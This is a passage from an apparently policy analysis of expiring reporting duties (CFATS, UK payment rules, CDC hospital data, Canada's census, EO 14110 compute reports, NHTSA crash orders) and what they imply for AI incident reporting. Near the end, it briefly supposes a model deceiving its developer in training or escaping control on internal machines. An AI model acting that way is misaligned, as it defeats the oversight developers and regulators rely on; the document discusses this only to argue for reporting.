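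Congress had to renew the program every few years, and it did so until 2023. CISA said the earlier renewals had broad bipartisan support. In July 2023, the House voted 409–1 to extend the program by two years. Much of the industry also wanted the extension, and the American Chemistry Council and the Society of Chemical Manufacturers and Affiliates urged the Senate to act, according to the trade publication Bulk Transporter.

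The Senate can pass a bill quickly if no senator objects. On July 26, Rand Paul of Kentucky objected to the bill renewing the chemical security program. His party leaders and the Democrats could have overcome his objection by spending several days on the bill, but the Senate was about to leave for recess. The program expired on July 28, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023).

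Paul argued that the rules duplicated the work of other agencies and favored big businesses that could afford compliance officers, according to Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards' expiry means rules will not be enforced*. ICIS's *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (2024) reported that he asked in a speech how the industry had worked "before the government got involved", and pointed to insurance as an answer. A renewal debate is supposed to test objections like these, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

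### What the agency could no longer see

After the authority expired, CISA told facilities in a notice, *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)*, that it would no longer require them to report their chemicals, inspect them, or make them follow their security plans. The watchlist checks also stopped, and companies can't do these themselves because only the government has access to the list.

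Four months into the lapse, Kelly Murray, who ran the agency's chemical security work, estimated in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023) that the agency had missed at least 200 facilities that had newly acquired dangerous chemicals. The agency had been checking about 9,000 names a month, so about 36,000 people had gone unchecked. It had also been making 160 inspections a month, more than a third of which found a security gap. Over four months, it therefore missed 640 inspections, more than 210 of which would have found a gap.

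These figures are all estimates that extend the rates from before July 2023. Nobody counted the 200 new facilities, because the reports that would have revealed them had stopped. Murray acknowledged that the agency no longer had an accurate national picture of where the chemicals were.

Her claim that the agency would likely have found another person with possible terrorist ties during the four months looks too strong. The watchlist checks had found more than ten such people in about eight years, and ten would mean one every nine or ten months. At that pace, the chance of finding at least one in four months is about one in three. It would be higher if the agency had been checking more names in recent years than at the start.

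GAO found that as of June 2026, nearly three years after CFATS lapsed, CISA had not assessed how the end of the program had affected security. GAO also asked to see the data collected while the program was running, but CISA no longer kept it in a form the auditors could readily review. If Congress wanted to revive CFATS now, it would have less evidence about the program than it had in 2023. This counts against the argument that an end date helps lawmakers learn.

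CFATS had been reviewed before the deadline. One audit, covered in HSToday's *DHS Should Take Actions to Measure Reduction in Chemical Facility Vulnerability*, found that the department had become better at identifying high-risk sites but still needed to measure how much safer the program made them. The House bill, however, only extended the existing program. CISA had been planning to tighten the physical and cyber security standards by regulation, and that work also stopped when the program expired.

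Congress has not restored the program. Chemistry World reported in the summer of 2023 that security experts expected it to return that autumn. In January 2024, the head of a chemical distributors' association told ICIS that Paul was still the main obstacle and had shown little interest in discussing the matter. Three years after the lapse, Paul's objection was still the main reason the program had not returned, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*.

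A revival would now be harder because CISA would have to hire and train inspectors again before it could do much with any new reports. Its chemical security staff fell from 214 in fiscal 2024 to 52 in fiscal 2025. Wider government staff cuts caused the drop, which came more than a year after the lapse.

### Large companies in Britain

Small suppliers often wait months for big customers to pay them. Since 2017, British regulations have required large companies and limited liability partnerships to report every six months on how they pay their invoices, and the government publishes the reports online. The regulations were due to expire on April 6, 2024.

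They also required the government to review them two years before that date. The review found that the policy was still needed to improve prompt payment, and that no lighter form of regulation would do the job as well, according to the Small Business Commissioner's *Government response to the Amendments to the Payment Practices and Performance Regulations*. A public consultation followed from January 30 to April 28, 2023. It asked whether to extend the regulations and what to add to the reports, such as figures on disputed invoices, as the consultation page, BEIS's *Amendments to the Payment Practices and Performance Regulations 2017*, explains. (BEIS was the business ministry at the time.)

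*The Reporting on Payment Practices and Performance (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) came into force on April 5, 2024, one day before the regulations they amended would have expired. They moved the end date to April 2031, with another review due by April 2029. They also required companies to report more, including the total value of payments, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Extension of payment practices reporting regulations* (2024).

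The government renewed the regulations on time, after a review, and with new content. This is probably the best example that supporters of a fixed term could cite. But the ministry that reviewed the regulations was also responsible for them, so the review was hardly independent. The process was also slow. Even with a favorable review, the government took 14 months to get from the start of the consultation to the new regulations, and it finished with one day to spare.

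### Why Britain managed it

The British renewal had an easier route through the legislature, where no single member could have done what Paul did. A minister drafted the new regulations under an existing act of Parliament. UK Parliament's *Reporting on Payment Practices and Performance (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) lists the procedure as "draft affirmative", which means both houses must approve the draft without amending it. A British government also usually has a majority in the House of Commons and controls most of its timetable.

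The American equivalent of the British case would be a rule that a federal agency could extend without Congress. The proposed AI reporting duties are in bills, so if one had an end date, extending it would take a new act of Congress. The British case is therefore weak evidence of whether Congress would renew an AI reporting law on time. CFATS is a closer comparison because it was also a federal duty to report to a federal agency, and only Congress could change its end date.

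AI reporting would start with weaker industry support than CFATS had. The main chemical industry groups lobbied for renewal and still didn't get it, whereas some AI developers would probably be glad to see the duty end. But AI now gets far more public attention than chemical plant security did in 2023, and a senator who let the duty lapse might have to defend that decision.

When chemical reporting lapsed, CISA lost track of which facilities held dangerous chemicals, because there were tens of thousands of possible sites. If AI reporting lapsed, officials would still know who the largest developers were, but they would lose information about what had gone wrong inside those companies.

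Even a short lapse could matter more for incident reports than it did for mortgage figures. A lender that missed a ten-day window in December 1985 could still publish its figures for the year. But if an AI law with a 72-hour reporting deadline lapsed for ten days, and a developer discovered a theft of model weights on the second day, the deadline would pass while the law was not in force. Unless Congress made the renewal retroactive, as it did with the cyber threat-sharing law, the developer might never have to report the theft.

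### When only the funding authorization expires

News stories about Congress often say that a program's "authorization" has expired, which can mean two things. One is that the government has lost the legal power to run the program and make companies comply, as happened with CFATS. The other is that an authorization of appropriations has expired. This is a clause that permits Congress to vote money for a program, often for a set number of years, though separate spending laws provide the money itself.

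Authorizations of appropriations regularly expire in the United States, and Congress often keeps funding the programs anyway. Their expiry doesn't by itself end a company's duty to report, because that duty is in a different clause.

Section 304 of the mortgage act required lenders to publish their figures. Section 307 authorized money, with no end date, to help match addresses to census tracts. Section 310 ended the authority under the whole act after four years. If Congress had instead put a two-year limit on the section 307 money and left out section 310, lenders would have had to keep publishing after the second year, though they might have had less help matching addresses to tracts.

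The June draft of the Great American AI Act authorized money for CAISI only through 2029, but the end of that funding period alone would not have released any developer from reporting. The end date that Cato and Roll Call found for CAISI's authorities would have been a much bigger problem for continued reporting.

An agency's power to charge fees can also expire separately from the rest of a law. The temporary funding law of September 2026 extended the Environmental Protection Agency's authority to collect fees under the Toxic Substances Control Act until December 11, the National Law Review reported. Without the extension, the agency would have lost the revenue, but chemical makers would still have had to obey the rest of the act. Congress had held hearings on amending the act earlier in the year but put the amendments off as the midterm elections approached. It did much the same with the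 mortgage act in the 1980s, repeatedly extending the expiration date without changing the content.

### The odds over twelve years

A shorter term means more renewal deadlines, and the law can lapse at each one. Suppose a legislature renews a law on time with probability 0.9, independently of earlier renewals. To stay in force for twelve years, a law with a three-year term needs renewals after three, six and nine years. The chance that all three are on time is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. A law with a ten-year term needs only one renewal in the same period, so its chance of avoiding a lapse is 0.9.

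The last column of the table shows what happens if each renewal has only a 0.7 chance of being on time.

| Term | Renewals needed in 12 years | Chance of no lapse (0.9 each) | Chance of no lapse (0.7 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 7 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 2 years | 5 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| 3 years | 3 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| 7 years | 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 10 years | 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Each renewal of a three-year law would need about a 97 percent chance of being on time for the law to match a ten-year law in the third column.

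The 0.9 is only an illustration, and the mortgage, chemical and payment laws can't provide a real figure because they were chosen for their good records. Laws that Congress renewed without dispute, or that expired without objection, are much less well documented. Finding the true rate would require listing every reporting law that ever had an end date and checking what happened to each. The state sunset reviews of the 1970s are no substitute, since they mostly covered agencies and their regulations.

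The assumption that renewals are independent is also doubtful, because the same people are often involved at the next deadline. Paul blocked the renewal of CFATS in 2023, and three years later he was the main obstacle to a long-term renewal of the cyber threat-sharing law, which had already lapsed twice.

Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the political climate is friendly for all twelve years, so that every renewal is on time, and a 20 percent chance that it is hostile, so that each renewal has only an even chance of being on time. Any single renewal still has a 0.9 chance of being on time, but the three-year law now avoids a lapse with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5³, or about 0.83, compared with 0.73 if renewals were independent. Linked renewals therefore make the three-year term look somewhat better. They also make a missed renewal more worrying, because it means that the climate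 is hostile and the next renewal has only an even chance.

A lapse can also make the next renewal harder, because staff leave and data becomes hard to retrieve, as happened at CISA. Successful renewals may make later ones easier, since companies and officials get used to the reports and more people come to rely on them.

The calculation also assumes that every renewal lasts a full term. Congress gave the mortgage act a five-year term in 1980, which set a deadline in 1985. It then created 13 more deadlines by extending the act for weeks or months at a time. If Congress has a 0.9 chance of renewing on time at each deadline, the chance of getting through 13 without a lapse is about one in four. Laws with a long original term can also get short extensions. Congress has extended the cyber threat-sharing law three times since its ten-year term ended, twice for a few months or less.

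Short extensions usually come in packages, so laws that have little to do with each other can expire together. The September 2026 funding law set the same end date, December 11, for the cyber protections and the chemical fees. If Congress put a future AI reporting duty into a similar package, a spending dispute could cause the duty and the legal protection for cyber threat-sharing to lapse at the same time.

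## What happens to participation when reporting becomes voluntary

After a reporting duty lapses, companies can usually keep reporting voluntarily. If nearly all of them do, a late renewal does little harm, and legal protection might be able to replace the duty. But if the companies with the most to report stop first, officials could lose much of the information they wanted even while most of the industry keeps reporting.

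The most useful evidence comes from agencies that asked for the same information under both mandatory and voluntary rules. American hospitals and Canadian households went from mandatory to voluntary reporting and back. Two changes are more informative than one, because a long-term trend can't easily explain participation that falls when reporting becomes voluntary and recovers when it becomes mandatory again.

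### American hospitals in 2024

From August 2020, American hospitals had to send figures on respiratory illness and hospital beds to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The government could exclude hospitals from Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, if they refused, according to *The Hospitalist*. The requirement ended on April 30, 2024, but CDC let hospitals keep reporting through the same web form and file uploads and "strongly" encouraged them to do so (*COVID-19 Hospital Data Reporting*, 2024). Reporting became mandatory again on November 1.

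| Period | Reporting | Evidence on participation |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 to April 2024 | Compulsory | In the median state, over 90% of hospitals reported COVID-19 admissions (September 2020 to December 2023) |
| May to October 2024 | Voluntary | 62% of hospitals said they sent capacity data electronically; two states were missing for months |
| From November 2024 | Compulsory | 5,257 hospitals reported in the first winter; no state was missing |

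The figure for the first period comes from *Extrapolating Sentinel Surveillance Information to Estimate National COVID Hospital Admission Rates*, which used CDC records. The 62 percent comes from a national survey of hospitals published by ASTP (2025), the health department's technology policy office. ASTP described the 2024 rate as only "slightly lower" than the 2023 rate, when reporting was still compulsory, so the survey evidently gives lower figures than CDC's records do. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that a third of hospitals stopped reporting.

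One reason is that 27 percent of the hospitals didn't know whether or how they sent the data, and only 12 percent said they did not send it electronically. Among those that gave a definite answer, about 84 percent said they were reporting. But the survey didn't measure how often hospitals reported, so one that filed for a few weeks in May and then stopped could truthfully have answered yes.

The missing states are clearer evidence of a change. CDC's *Weekly United States Hospitalization Metrics By Jurisdiction* lists the places with no data each week. Starting in the first full week after the reporting duty ended, Massachusetts had no data for 21 weeks in a row and Minnesota had none for 17, then none for two more weeks in the autumn. West Virginia was missing for nine weeks. CDC's *Weekly Hospital Respiratory Data (HRD) Metrics By Jurisdiction* shows that only small island territories have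 been missing since the duty returned.

CDC doesn't explain the gaps in its notes. The hospitals in Massachusetts probably didn't all decide separately to stop in the same week. State governments, hospital associations and software vendors can upload data for many hospitals at once, so a single organization may have stopped sending a whole state's figures. Or CDC may have withheld a state's data because too few hospitals had reported. Either way, the country lost the figures for two states with a combined population of about 13 million.

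When hospital reporting became mandatory again, the requirement covered more than the earlier one had. *Trends in Respiratory Virus-associated Hospitalizations* (Lee, Fine and colleagues, 2026) describes the winter of 2024–2025 as the first complete season in which all American hospitals reported on COVID-19, flu and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus, a common lung infection). RSV reporting had been voluntary until then. CDC's *Hospital Respiratory Data Webinar* also lists psychiatric and rehabilitation units among the newly covered facilities. The 5,257 hospitals therefore aren't directly comparable with the earlier period.

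### What CDC did without the duty

CDC kept publishing the voluntary figures but stopped relying on them for its main measure. In its *COVID-19 Update for the United States* (2024), the agency announced that the hospital figures on its COVID-19 home page would now come from COVID-NET, which covers only part of the country. CDC's reports no longer included flu admissions for the rest of the season, according to Axios' *Turning point*. CDC also warned in its *Weekly United States Hospitalization Metrics by Jurisdiction* (2024) that the voluntary data "might not be complete or representative of all hospitals".

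HHS also stopped updating its *COVID-19 Hospital Data Coverage Summary*, which had shown how well each type of hospital was complying. An agency has little reason to publish compliance rates once reporting is voluntary, so ending a reporting requirement can also remove one of the better ways to measure its effect.

Data collection also took time to restart. Hospitals had to report flu admissions again from November 1, but in late November CDC still planned to show the figures only "once sufficient data has been collected" (*Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report*, 2024).

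CDC could manage for six months because it had a sample to fall back on and years of nearly complete reports to check it against. *Extrapolating Sentinel Surveillance Information* used those compulsory reports to test whether the sample could produce a good estimate of national admissions. An agency that has never had complete reports can't run such a test.

### Who stops reporting, and how that biases the data

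In 2023, before hospitals' reporting duty ended, the epidemiologist Marisa Eisenberg told The Hospitalist that large hospitals might keep reporting, while short-staffed hospitals in poor areas might stop. ASTP's survey is consistent with her prediction but doesn't test it. Hospitals with fewer than 100 beds did 6.1 of eight kinds of public health reporting on average, compared with 6.8 for those with more than 400. But the small hospitals also did less of the four compulsory core kinds, so they may just have fewer staff for any reporting.

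The effect on the data depends on how many stop and how different they are from the rest. If a share *r* of hospitals reports, the error in the average is

(1 − *r*) × (average among those that report − average among those that don't).

Suppose, as an invented example, that all hospitals are the same size and 80 percent of them report. If the beds are 70 percent full in the hospitals that report and 90 percent full in those that don't, the reported average is 70 percent, four points below the true average of 74. If both groups were 70 percent full, the reported average would be correct even if half the hospitals had stopped reporting.

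Agencies usually check for this kind of bias by comparing organizations that report with those that don't, using characteristics the agencies already know. American nursing homes show the limits of this check. They had to report how many residents had received the latest COVID-19 vaccine, but could choose whether to report on flu and RSV vaccines.

| | COVID-19 vaccine (compulsory) | Flu vaccine (voluntary) | RSV vaccine (voluntary) |
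|---|---|---|---|
| Homes reporting, December 2023 | 96.9% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| Homes reporting, November 2024 | 92.9% | 59.4% | 51.8% |
| Residents vaccinated, December 2023 | 33.1% | 72.0% | 9.8% |
| Residents vaccinated, November 2024 | 29.7% | 58.4% | 17.9% |

In both 2023 and 2024, the nursing homes that volunteered flu and RSV vaccination figures resembled all nursing homes in region, size and the social vulnerability of their area. But when the share of homes reporting on flu vaccines tripled, the vaccination rate they reported fell from 72 to 58 percent. The 2023 figures come from *Coverage with Influenza, Respiratory Syncytial Virus, and Updated COVID-19 Vaccines*, and the 2024 figures from *Coverage with Influenza, Respiratory Syncytial Virus, and COVID-19 Vaccines*.

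Part of the fall must be due to timing, since the second count came a month earlier in the season. But the flu rate fell by about a fifth, while the COVID-19 rate, which nearly every home reported, fell by only about a tenth. The larger drop for flu would make sense if homes with high flu vaccination rates had volunteered first. It isn't proof, because the two vaccines differ and the RSV rate rose (its vaccine was new in 2023). Still, two groups of homes can match in size and region but differ in what the agency wants to measure.

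### Canada's voluntary census form

Canada's long-form census, which asks a sample of households about subjects such as income, work and housing, was compulsory in 2006 and had a response rate of 94 percent. The government replaced it with a voluntary National Household Survey for 2011, and the rate fell to 69 percent. A new government made the long form compulsory again, and the rate in 2016 was 98 percent.

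Statistics Canada had expected the response rate to fall and tried to make up for it by sending the voluntary survey to about one household in three, instead of one in five. The voluntary survey probably did at least gather more responses than the compulsory one, since 69 percent of one-third is 23 percent of all households, while 94 percent of one-fifth is 19 percent.

The data were still worse, because a bigger sample reduces random error but doesn't remove the difference between people who answer and people who don't. Statistics Canada withheld the results for more than 1,000 small communities because too few people had responded, even though it had raised the nonresponse rate at which it withheld an area's figures from 25 percent in 2006 to 50 percent in 2011. It also advised against comparing the survey's low-income figures with those from earlier censuses.

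This case is the strongest evidence here about compulsion, because the response rate fell when the law stopped requiring an answer and recovered when the requirement returned. But the 2010 decision was very controversial, and the publicity could have raised or lowered the response rate. Households also differ from companies in their reasons for not responding. Most people who ignored the long form were probably busy or uninterested rather than hiding something.

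### The American test in 2003

The American Community Survey, which the U.S. Census Bureau was developing in 2003 to replace the census long form, is compulsory. Some members of Congress wanted to make it voluntary, so the bureau tested the change that March and April. It told the households in its sample that they could choose whether to answer, and compared the results with those from the compulsory survey.

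The share of households that mailed back the form fell by more than 20 percentage points. Total responses fell much less, because the bureau telephoned people who hadn't answered and then sent interviewers to visit a sample of those who remained. This follow-up made the survey more expensive, and the bureau estimated that keeping the results equally reliable under voluntary rules would cost at least $59 million more a year. It also warned that the data would suffer for areas where response was already low and for small population groups.

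An agency can therefore partly offset the effect of making reporting voluntary by spending more on follow-up. This works for households because the bureau has a list of addresses and knows which ones haven't replied.

### Employers and telephone companies

Companies are a closer comparison to AI developers than households are, though there is less evidence about them. Since 2017, British employers with at least 250 staff have had to publish the difference between men's and women's average pay. On March 24, 2020, less than two weeks before that year's deadline for private companies, the government and the equality regulator suspended enforcement because of the pandemic. More than 10,000 employers had reported the year before, but only about half as many did so by the 2020 deadline.

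The duty stayed in the regulations, so this was non-enforcement rather than expiry. Personnel departments were dealing with an emergency, and some would have missed the deadline under any rules, so the case could understate voluntary participation. It could also overstate it, because some of the employers that reported had filed before the announcement, when they still expected a penalty. When the regulator resumed enforcement in October 2021, the number of employers reporting went back above 10,000.

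The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had required American landline companies to report large outages since the early 1990s, but mobile and satellite companies had no such duty. An industry advisory council organized a trial in which they could report voluntarily. The FCC concluded that participation had been spotty and the information poor. In 2004 it required them to report too, and it also began to treat outage reports as confidential, partly out of concern that terrorists could use them.

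This case resembles AI in several respects, with a limited number of large companies reporting embarrassing technical failures to a federal agency. But the conclusion about the trial is much weaker evidence than the Canadian response rates, because it is the verbal judgment of a regulator that was proposing to extend its own rules.

Companies and hospitals can also take part without sending very useful data. Medicare has tested two new measures of hospital quality, covering deaths and readmissions, on a voluntary basis. According to a 2024 presentation by Quality Reporting Center, about a third of eligible hospitals took part, and about three-quarters of those would not have met the standards for the data. If both fractions are right, only about one in 12 eligible hospitals sent data that met the standards.

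### Why some voluntary reporting holds up

The hospitals had good reason to expect mandatory reporting to return. Federal officials proposed a new version of the requirement in April 2024, before the old one had expired, and *COVID-19* (Lugo, 2024) informed members of a hospital association of the proposal. On August 2, CDC announced that reporting would become mandatory again in November. A hospital that dismantled its reporting system in May would have had to rebuild it within six months. Hospitals' behavior during the voluntary period is therefore weak evidence of what they would have done if the requirement had ended permanently.

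Many more nursing homes were reporting flu and RSV vaccinations by November 2024, possibly because a new federal rule was due to make those reports compulsory in January 2025. But British employers were told only that enforcement was suspended for one year, and about half of them stopped reporting, so the prospect of renewed enforcement doesn't always keep organizations participating.

Hospitals also respond to rewards. One Medicare program gives them bonus points for sending data to public health registries, which collect information on particular diseases. ASTP found that the share of hospitals doing so rose from 65 percent in 2021 to 81 percent in 2024. Over the same period, the share electronically reporting individual disease cases rose from 53 to 84 percent after that became compulsory. Participation in the optional, rewarded reporting was therefore almost as high as in the compulsory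 reporting, although the two involve different information and different amounts of work.

Akin Demehin of the American Hospital Association told The Hospitalist that "well over 90%" of hospitals had reported COVID-19 data voluntarily in 2020, before Medicare threatened to exclude those that didn't. His association wanted mandatory reporting to end, so the figure helped its case, but it is plausible. At the time, the federal government was using hospital reports to decide where to send scarce supplies of remdesivir, an antiviral drug, so hospitals that reported their patients could get medicine for them.

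Feedback may also encourage participation. *The step from a voluntary to a mandatory national nosocomial infection surveillance* describes how in 1997 Germany began tracking hospital-acquired infections through a voluntary system that gave each unit its own results confidentially. In 2005 a national health committee nevertheless required every department that treated very small newborns to join. According to the article, the media and patients in many countries pressed for compulsory and public reporting.

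### Five developers

Hospital reporting could lose a few hundred participants and still cover most of the country, but an AI reporting system would have far fewer participants. In a hypothetical industry, five developers have 20, 10, 5, 3 and 2 reportable incidents in a year, 40 in total. The duty to report expires, and one developer stops reporting.

| Developer that stops | Developers still reporting | Incidents covered | Total an official would estimate |
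|---|---|---|---|
| The one with 20 incidents | 80% | 50% | 25 |
| The one with 10 | 80% | 75% | 38 |
| The one with 5 | 80% | 88% | 44 |
| The one with 3 | 80% | 93% | 46 |
| The one with 2 | 80% | 95% | 48 |

Participation is 80 percent in every row, but the share of incidents reported ranges from half to nearly all. The last column shows the total an official would estimate by assuming that the missing developer had the average number of incidents of the other four. If the first developer has left, the others average five incidents each, so the official estimates 25 incidents in total instead of the true 40.

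If the developer that left were chosen at random, coverage would average 80 percent, the same as participation. With thousands of hospitals, random departures would tend to balance out, and coverage would stay near the average. With five developers, only one leaves, so coverage could be any value in the table even if that developer didn't leave to hide anything.

The reported trend could also be wrong. Suppose the first developer stops reporting, and incidents then rise by a quarter at every company. The true total rises from 40 to 50, but the reported total falls from 40 to 25 because only the other four developers still report.

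Compute reports could reduce the error if they were still compulsory. If they showed that the first developer accounted for 45 percent of the industry's training computation, an official could assume that it also had 45 percent of the incidents. The 20 reported incidents would then be the other 55 percent, for an estimated total of about 36. That is much closer to 40, but it depends on incidents rising in proportion to computation, which nobody has shown.

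### Which developer would leave?

The hospital and census cases mostly involve people who stop reporting because it takes effort. If AI developers stop for the same reason, the smallest companies would leave first, as Eisenberg expected of hospitals. In the example, losing the two smallest would cut participation to 60 percent but leave 88 percent of incidents covered. Supporters of voluntary sharing could reasonably accept that loss.

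If companies leave because of what the reports reveal, the developer with the most incidents has the strongest reason to leave. If the two developers with the most incidents left, participation would again be 60 percent, but coverage would be only 25 percent. Legal protection would weaken this reason to leave, but not as much if people could still guess which company had filed a report.

It is unclear from these cases which motive would be stronger. Voluntary reporting did badly among British employers and American phone companies, perhaps because both had something embarrassing to disclose. But the pandemic makes the British result hard to interpret, and there is little evidence on the phone companies. A hospital's count of occupied beds is rarely evidence against it, so the hospital case probably overstates how well voluntary reporting would work for AI incidents.

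Public attention, however, discourages leading AI developers from withdrawing, whereas few people would notice if one hospital out of 5,000 stopped reporting. A leading developer that announced its withdrawal would be in the news that day, and investors, customers and legislators might ask why. A large developer that hopes to prevent a new law therefore has a reason to keep filing, at least while legislators are watching.

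That pressure only works if outsiders can see that a company has stopped reporting. Hospitals report every week, so a missing report is obvious, but a year without incident reports from a developer might just mean that it had no incidents. A missing quarterly risk summary is easier to notice because everyone knows when the next one is due, although the public would still need to learn from the agency that it hadn't arrived.

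Follow-up has the same limitation, even though an official could telephone five developers in an afternoon, at far less cost than sending interviewers to thousands of homes. The Census Bureau's interviewers knew which households had not returned a form, whereas the official would have to ask each developer whether anything had happened and accept the answer.

Some incidents would be known to people outside the developer even if it didn't report them. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, had a victim outside the company whose agents caused it, and a victim can go to the police or the press. But when a model deceives its developer during training, or escapes the developer's control on internal machines, the only record may be in the developer's own logs. CDC could turn to a sample of hospitals when national reporting became voluntary, but no outside sample exists for these internal incidents.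 If the developer stops reporting, officials may not learn about them.

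## What happened to AI compute and crash reports when the rules changed

Two American reporting duties are a closer match for AI developers than the duties on hospitals and households. In January 2024 the Commerce Department began collecting information from companies that were building or planning very large AI models, and a year later a new president revoked the order behind it. Since 2021 the federal road safety regulator has required reports of crashes involving cars that drive themselves or help the driver steer. The regulator has restarted that duty's three-year term twice.

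### What developers had to tell the Commerce Department

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for reports from AI developers as well as cloud companies' reports on foreign customers. He based the developer reports on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from companies to find out whether American industry can support national defense.

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), in the Federal Register, applied its threshold of 10^26 training operations to these reports too, but lowered it to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences. It also required companies to report the location and computing power of any cluster with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second.

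Compute decided who had to report, but the reports covered much more. The department's notice in the Federal Register (2024) lists what the order required from developers:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it from attack;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities such as helping to make a biological weapon;
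- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security.

In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would make these reports quarterly. Each would cover the past quarter and anything planned for the next six months, so officials could learn of a training run before it began. A company that no longer met the requirements could stop reporting only after filing seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed, which would take nearly two years.

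The department justified the rule on defense grounds. It expected makers of military equipment to build these models into their products, so it wanted to know how many companies were developing the models and how reliable the models were. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, noted that broader worries, including discrimination and job losses, had driven the order. A developer that objected to reporting might have raised this difference between the rule's justification and the order's motives in court.

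### One survey, then revocation

The department did collect some information through a mandatory survey, which it issued on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Companies that had answered in full would have had to report only changes under the quarterly rule. The answers are confidential under the Defense Production Act, and there seems to be no public count of the companies that replied.

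Comments on the quarterly rule closed on October 11, 2024. The department had not issued a final version by January 20, 2025, when President Trump took office and revoked Order 14110. A note in the U.S. Code cites the revocation as section 2(ggg) of Order 14148, which the Congressional Research Service lists under the title "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". On January 23, Trump told agencies to review their actions under the old order and to suspend or rescind any that conflicted with his own AI policy.

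The companies' reports probably had little influence on the decision. In July 2024, two months before the department proposed the quarterly rule, the Republican Party's platform promised to repeal the order.

The Defense Production Act's end date didn't matter either. The act's power to collect information was due to expire on September 30, 2025, unless Congress renewed it, but the revocation came more than eight months earlier. Trump left that power in place, and the department held it through an older order, so it could have kept surveying AI companies if the new administration had wanted it to. The end date would matter only if a president wanted to restart the reports.

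A fixed term would not have protected the reporting requirements in Biden's AI order. Even if the order had a three-year term ending in October 2026, Trump could still have revoked it on the first day of his second term.

### Did developers go on disclosing compute?

Public records can't show how much information officials lost after the revocation, because a developer could have reported details confidentially to the Commerce Department without publishing them. Developers could still publish their training compute after the revocation.

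Some developers publish enough for outsiders to estimate how much compute was used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the model's parameter count by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, then by six. Meta announced in 2024 that the largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches Meta's published total.

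Other developers have published much less, and some began withholding information before they had any duty to report it. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute in March 2023, seven months before Biden signed his order.

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, fills some of these gaps with estimates based on clues such as the number of chips a developer used. It estimated that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, both released in 2025, each used more than 10^26 operations, which would put both above the threshold in the revoked order. Under the quarterly rule, officials would have had xAI's own account of each model.

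Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025. In the 2025 edition, training compute was one of the subjects companies were least open about.

The rise and fall roughly match the life of Order 14110, but the order probably didn't cause them, because it never required companies to publish anything. The researchers also changed their methods in 2024 by asking companies to submit information, which made higher scores easier to get. In 2025 they introduced new indicators and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14. The index therefore provides no evidence that publication made up for the missing reports, but it can't show that ending the reports made companies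 more secretive.

### Crash reports from automated cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States. Before 2021, it had few sources of timely information about crashes involving automated driving, and those sources varied by manufacturer, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. In June 2021, it ordered more than 100 companies to start reporting these crashes.

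The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system is meant to do all the driving in at least some conditions, as in a robotaxi. "Level 2" driver assistance can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver has to pay attention throughout. A crash may be reportable if either was in use within the 30 seconds before it.

A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The reports are close in content to AI incident reports, because a company tells a federal agency that its own software was operating when something went wrong.

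| Version | Issued | End date | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | June 29, 2021 | June 29, 2024 | Began crash reporting |
| First amendment | August 5, 2021 | June 29, 2024 | Moved reporting to a new website |
| Second amendment | April 5, 2023 | April 5, 2026 | Gave companies five days to report some less serious crashes |
| Third amendment | April 24, 2025 | April 24, 2028 | Cut the number of reportable crashes and relaxed deadlines |

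NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) kept the original end date. The *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) and *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) each started a new three-year term from its day of issue. Unless the agency acts again, the reporting duty will expire after almost seven years.

The agency could do this without Congress because vehicle safety law already lets it order "any person to file reports". As with the British payment regulations, the people who ran the scheme could also extend it, but they left far more time before each deadline than the British did. The second amendment came almost 15 months before the first term was due to end, and the third came more than 11 months before the next deadline.

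Those dates suggest that the approaching deadline didn't prompt either review. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023), a summary by two lawyers, describes the second amendment as a response to industry concerns. The agency seems to have changed the order when it wanted different reports, and the new text included a new term.

### A recommendation to repeal it

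Crash reporting nearly ended, as compute reporting did. In December 2024, Reuters reported that Trump's transition team had recommended repealing the crash-reporting order because it demanded "excessive" data. Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes* repeated the story, including a claim from people close to Tesla executives that the company "despises" the requirement.

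Tesla had reported more than 1,500 crashes by then, and 40 of the 45 fatal crashes in the data. But Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Reuters that Tesla had more cars with driver assistance on the road than other companies and collected more data from them as they drove. Its totals may therefore reflect how closely it monitors its cars as much as how safe they are.

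NHTSA kept the order but reduced what companies had to report.

| | Before June 16, 2025 | Since June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline after a death, a hospital visit or a struck pedestrian | 1 day | 5 days |
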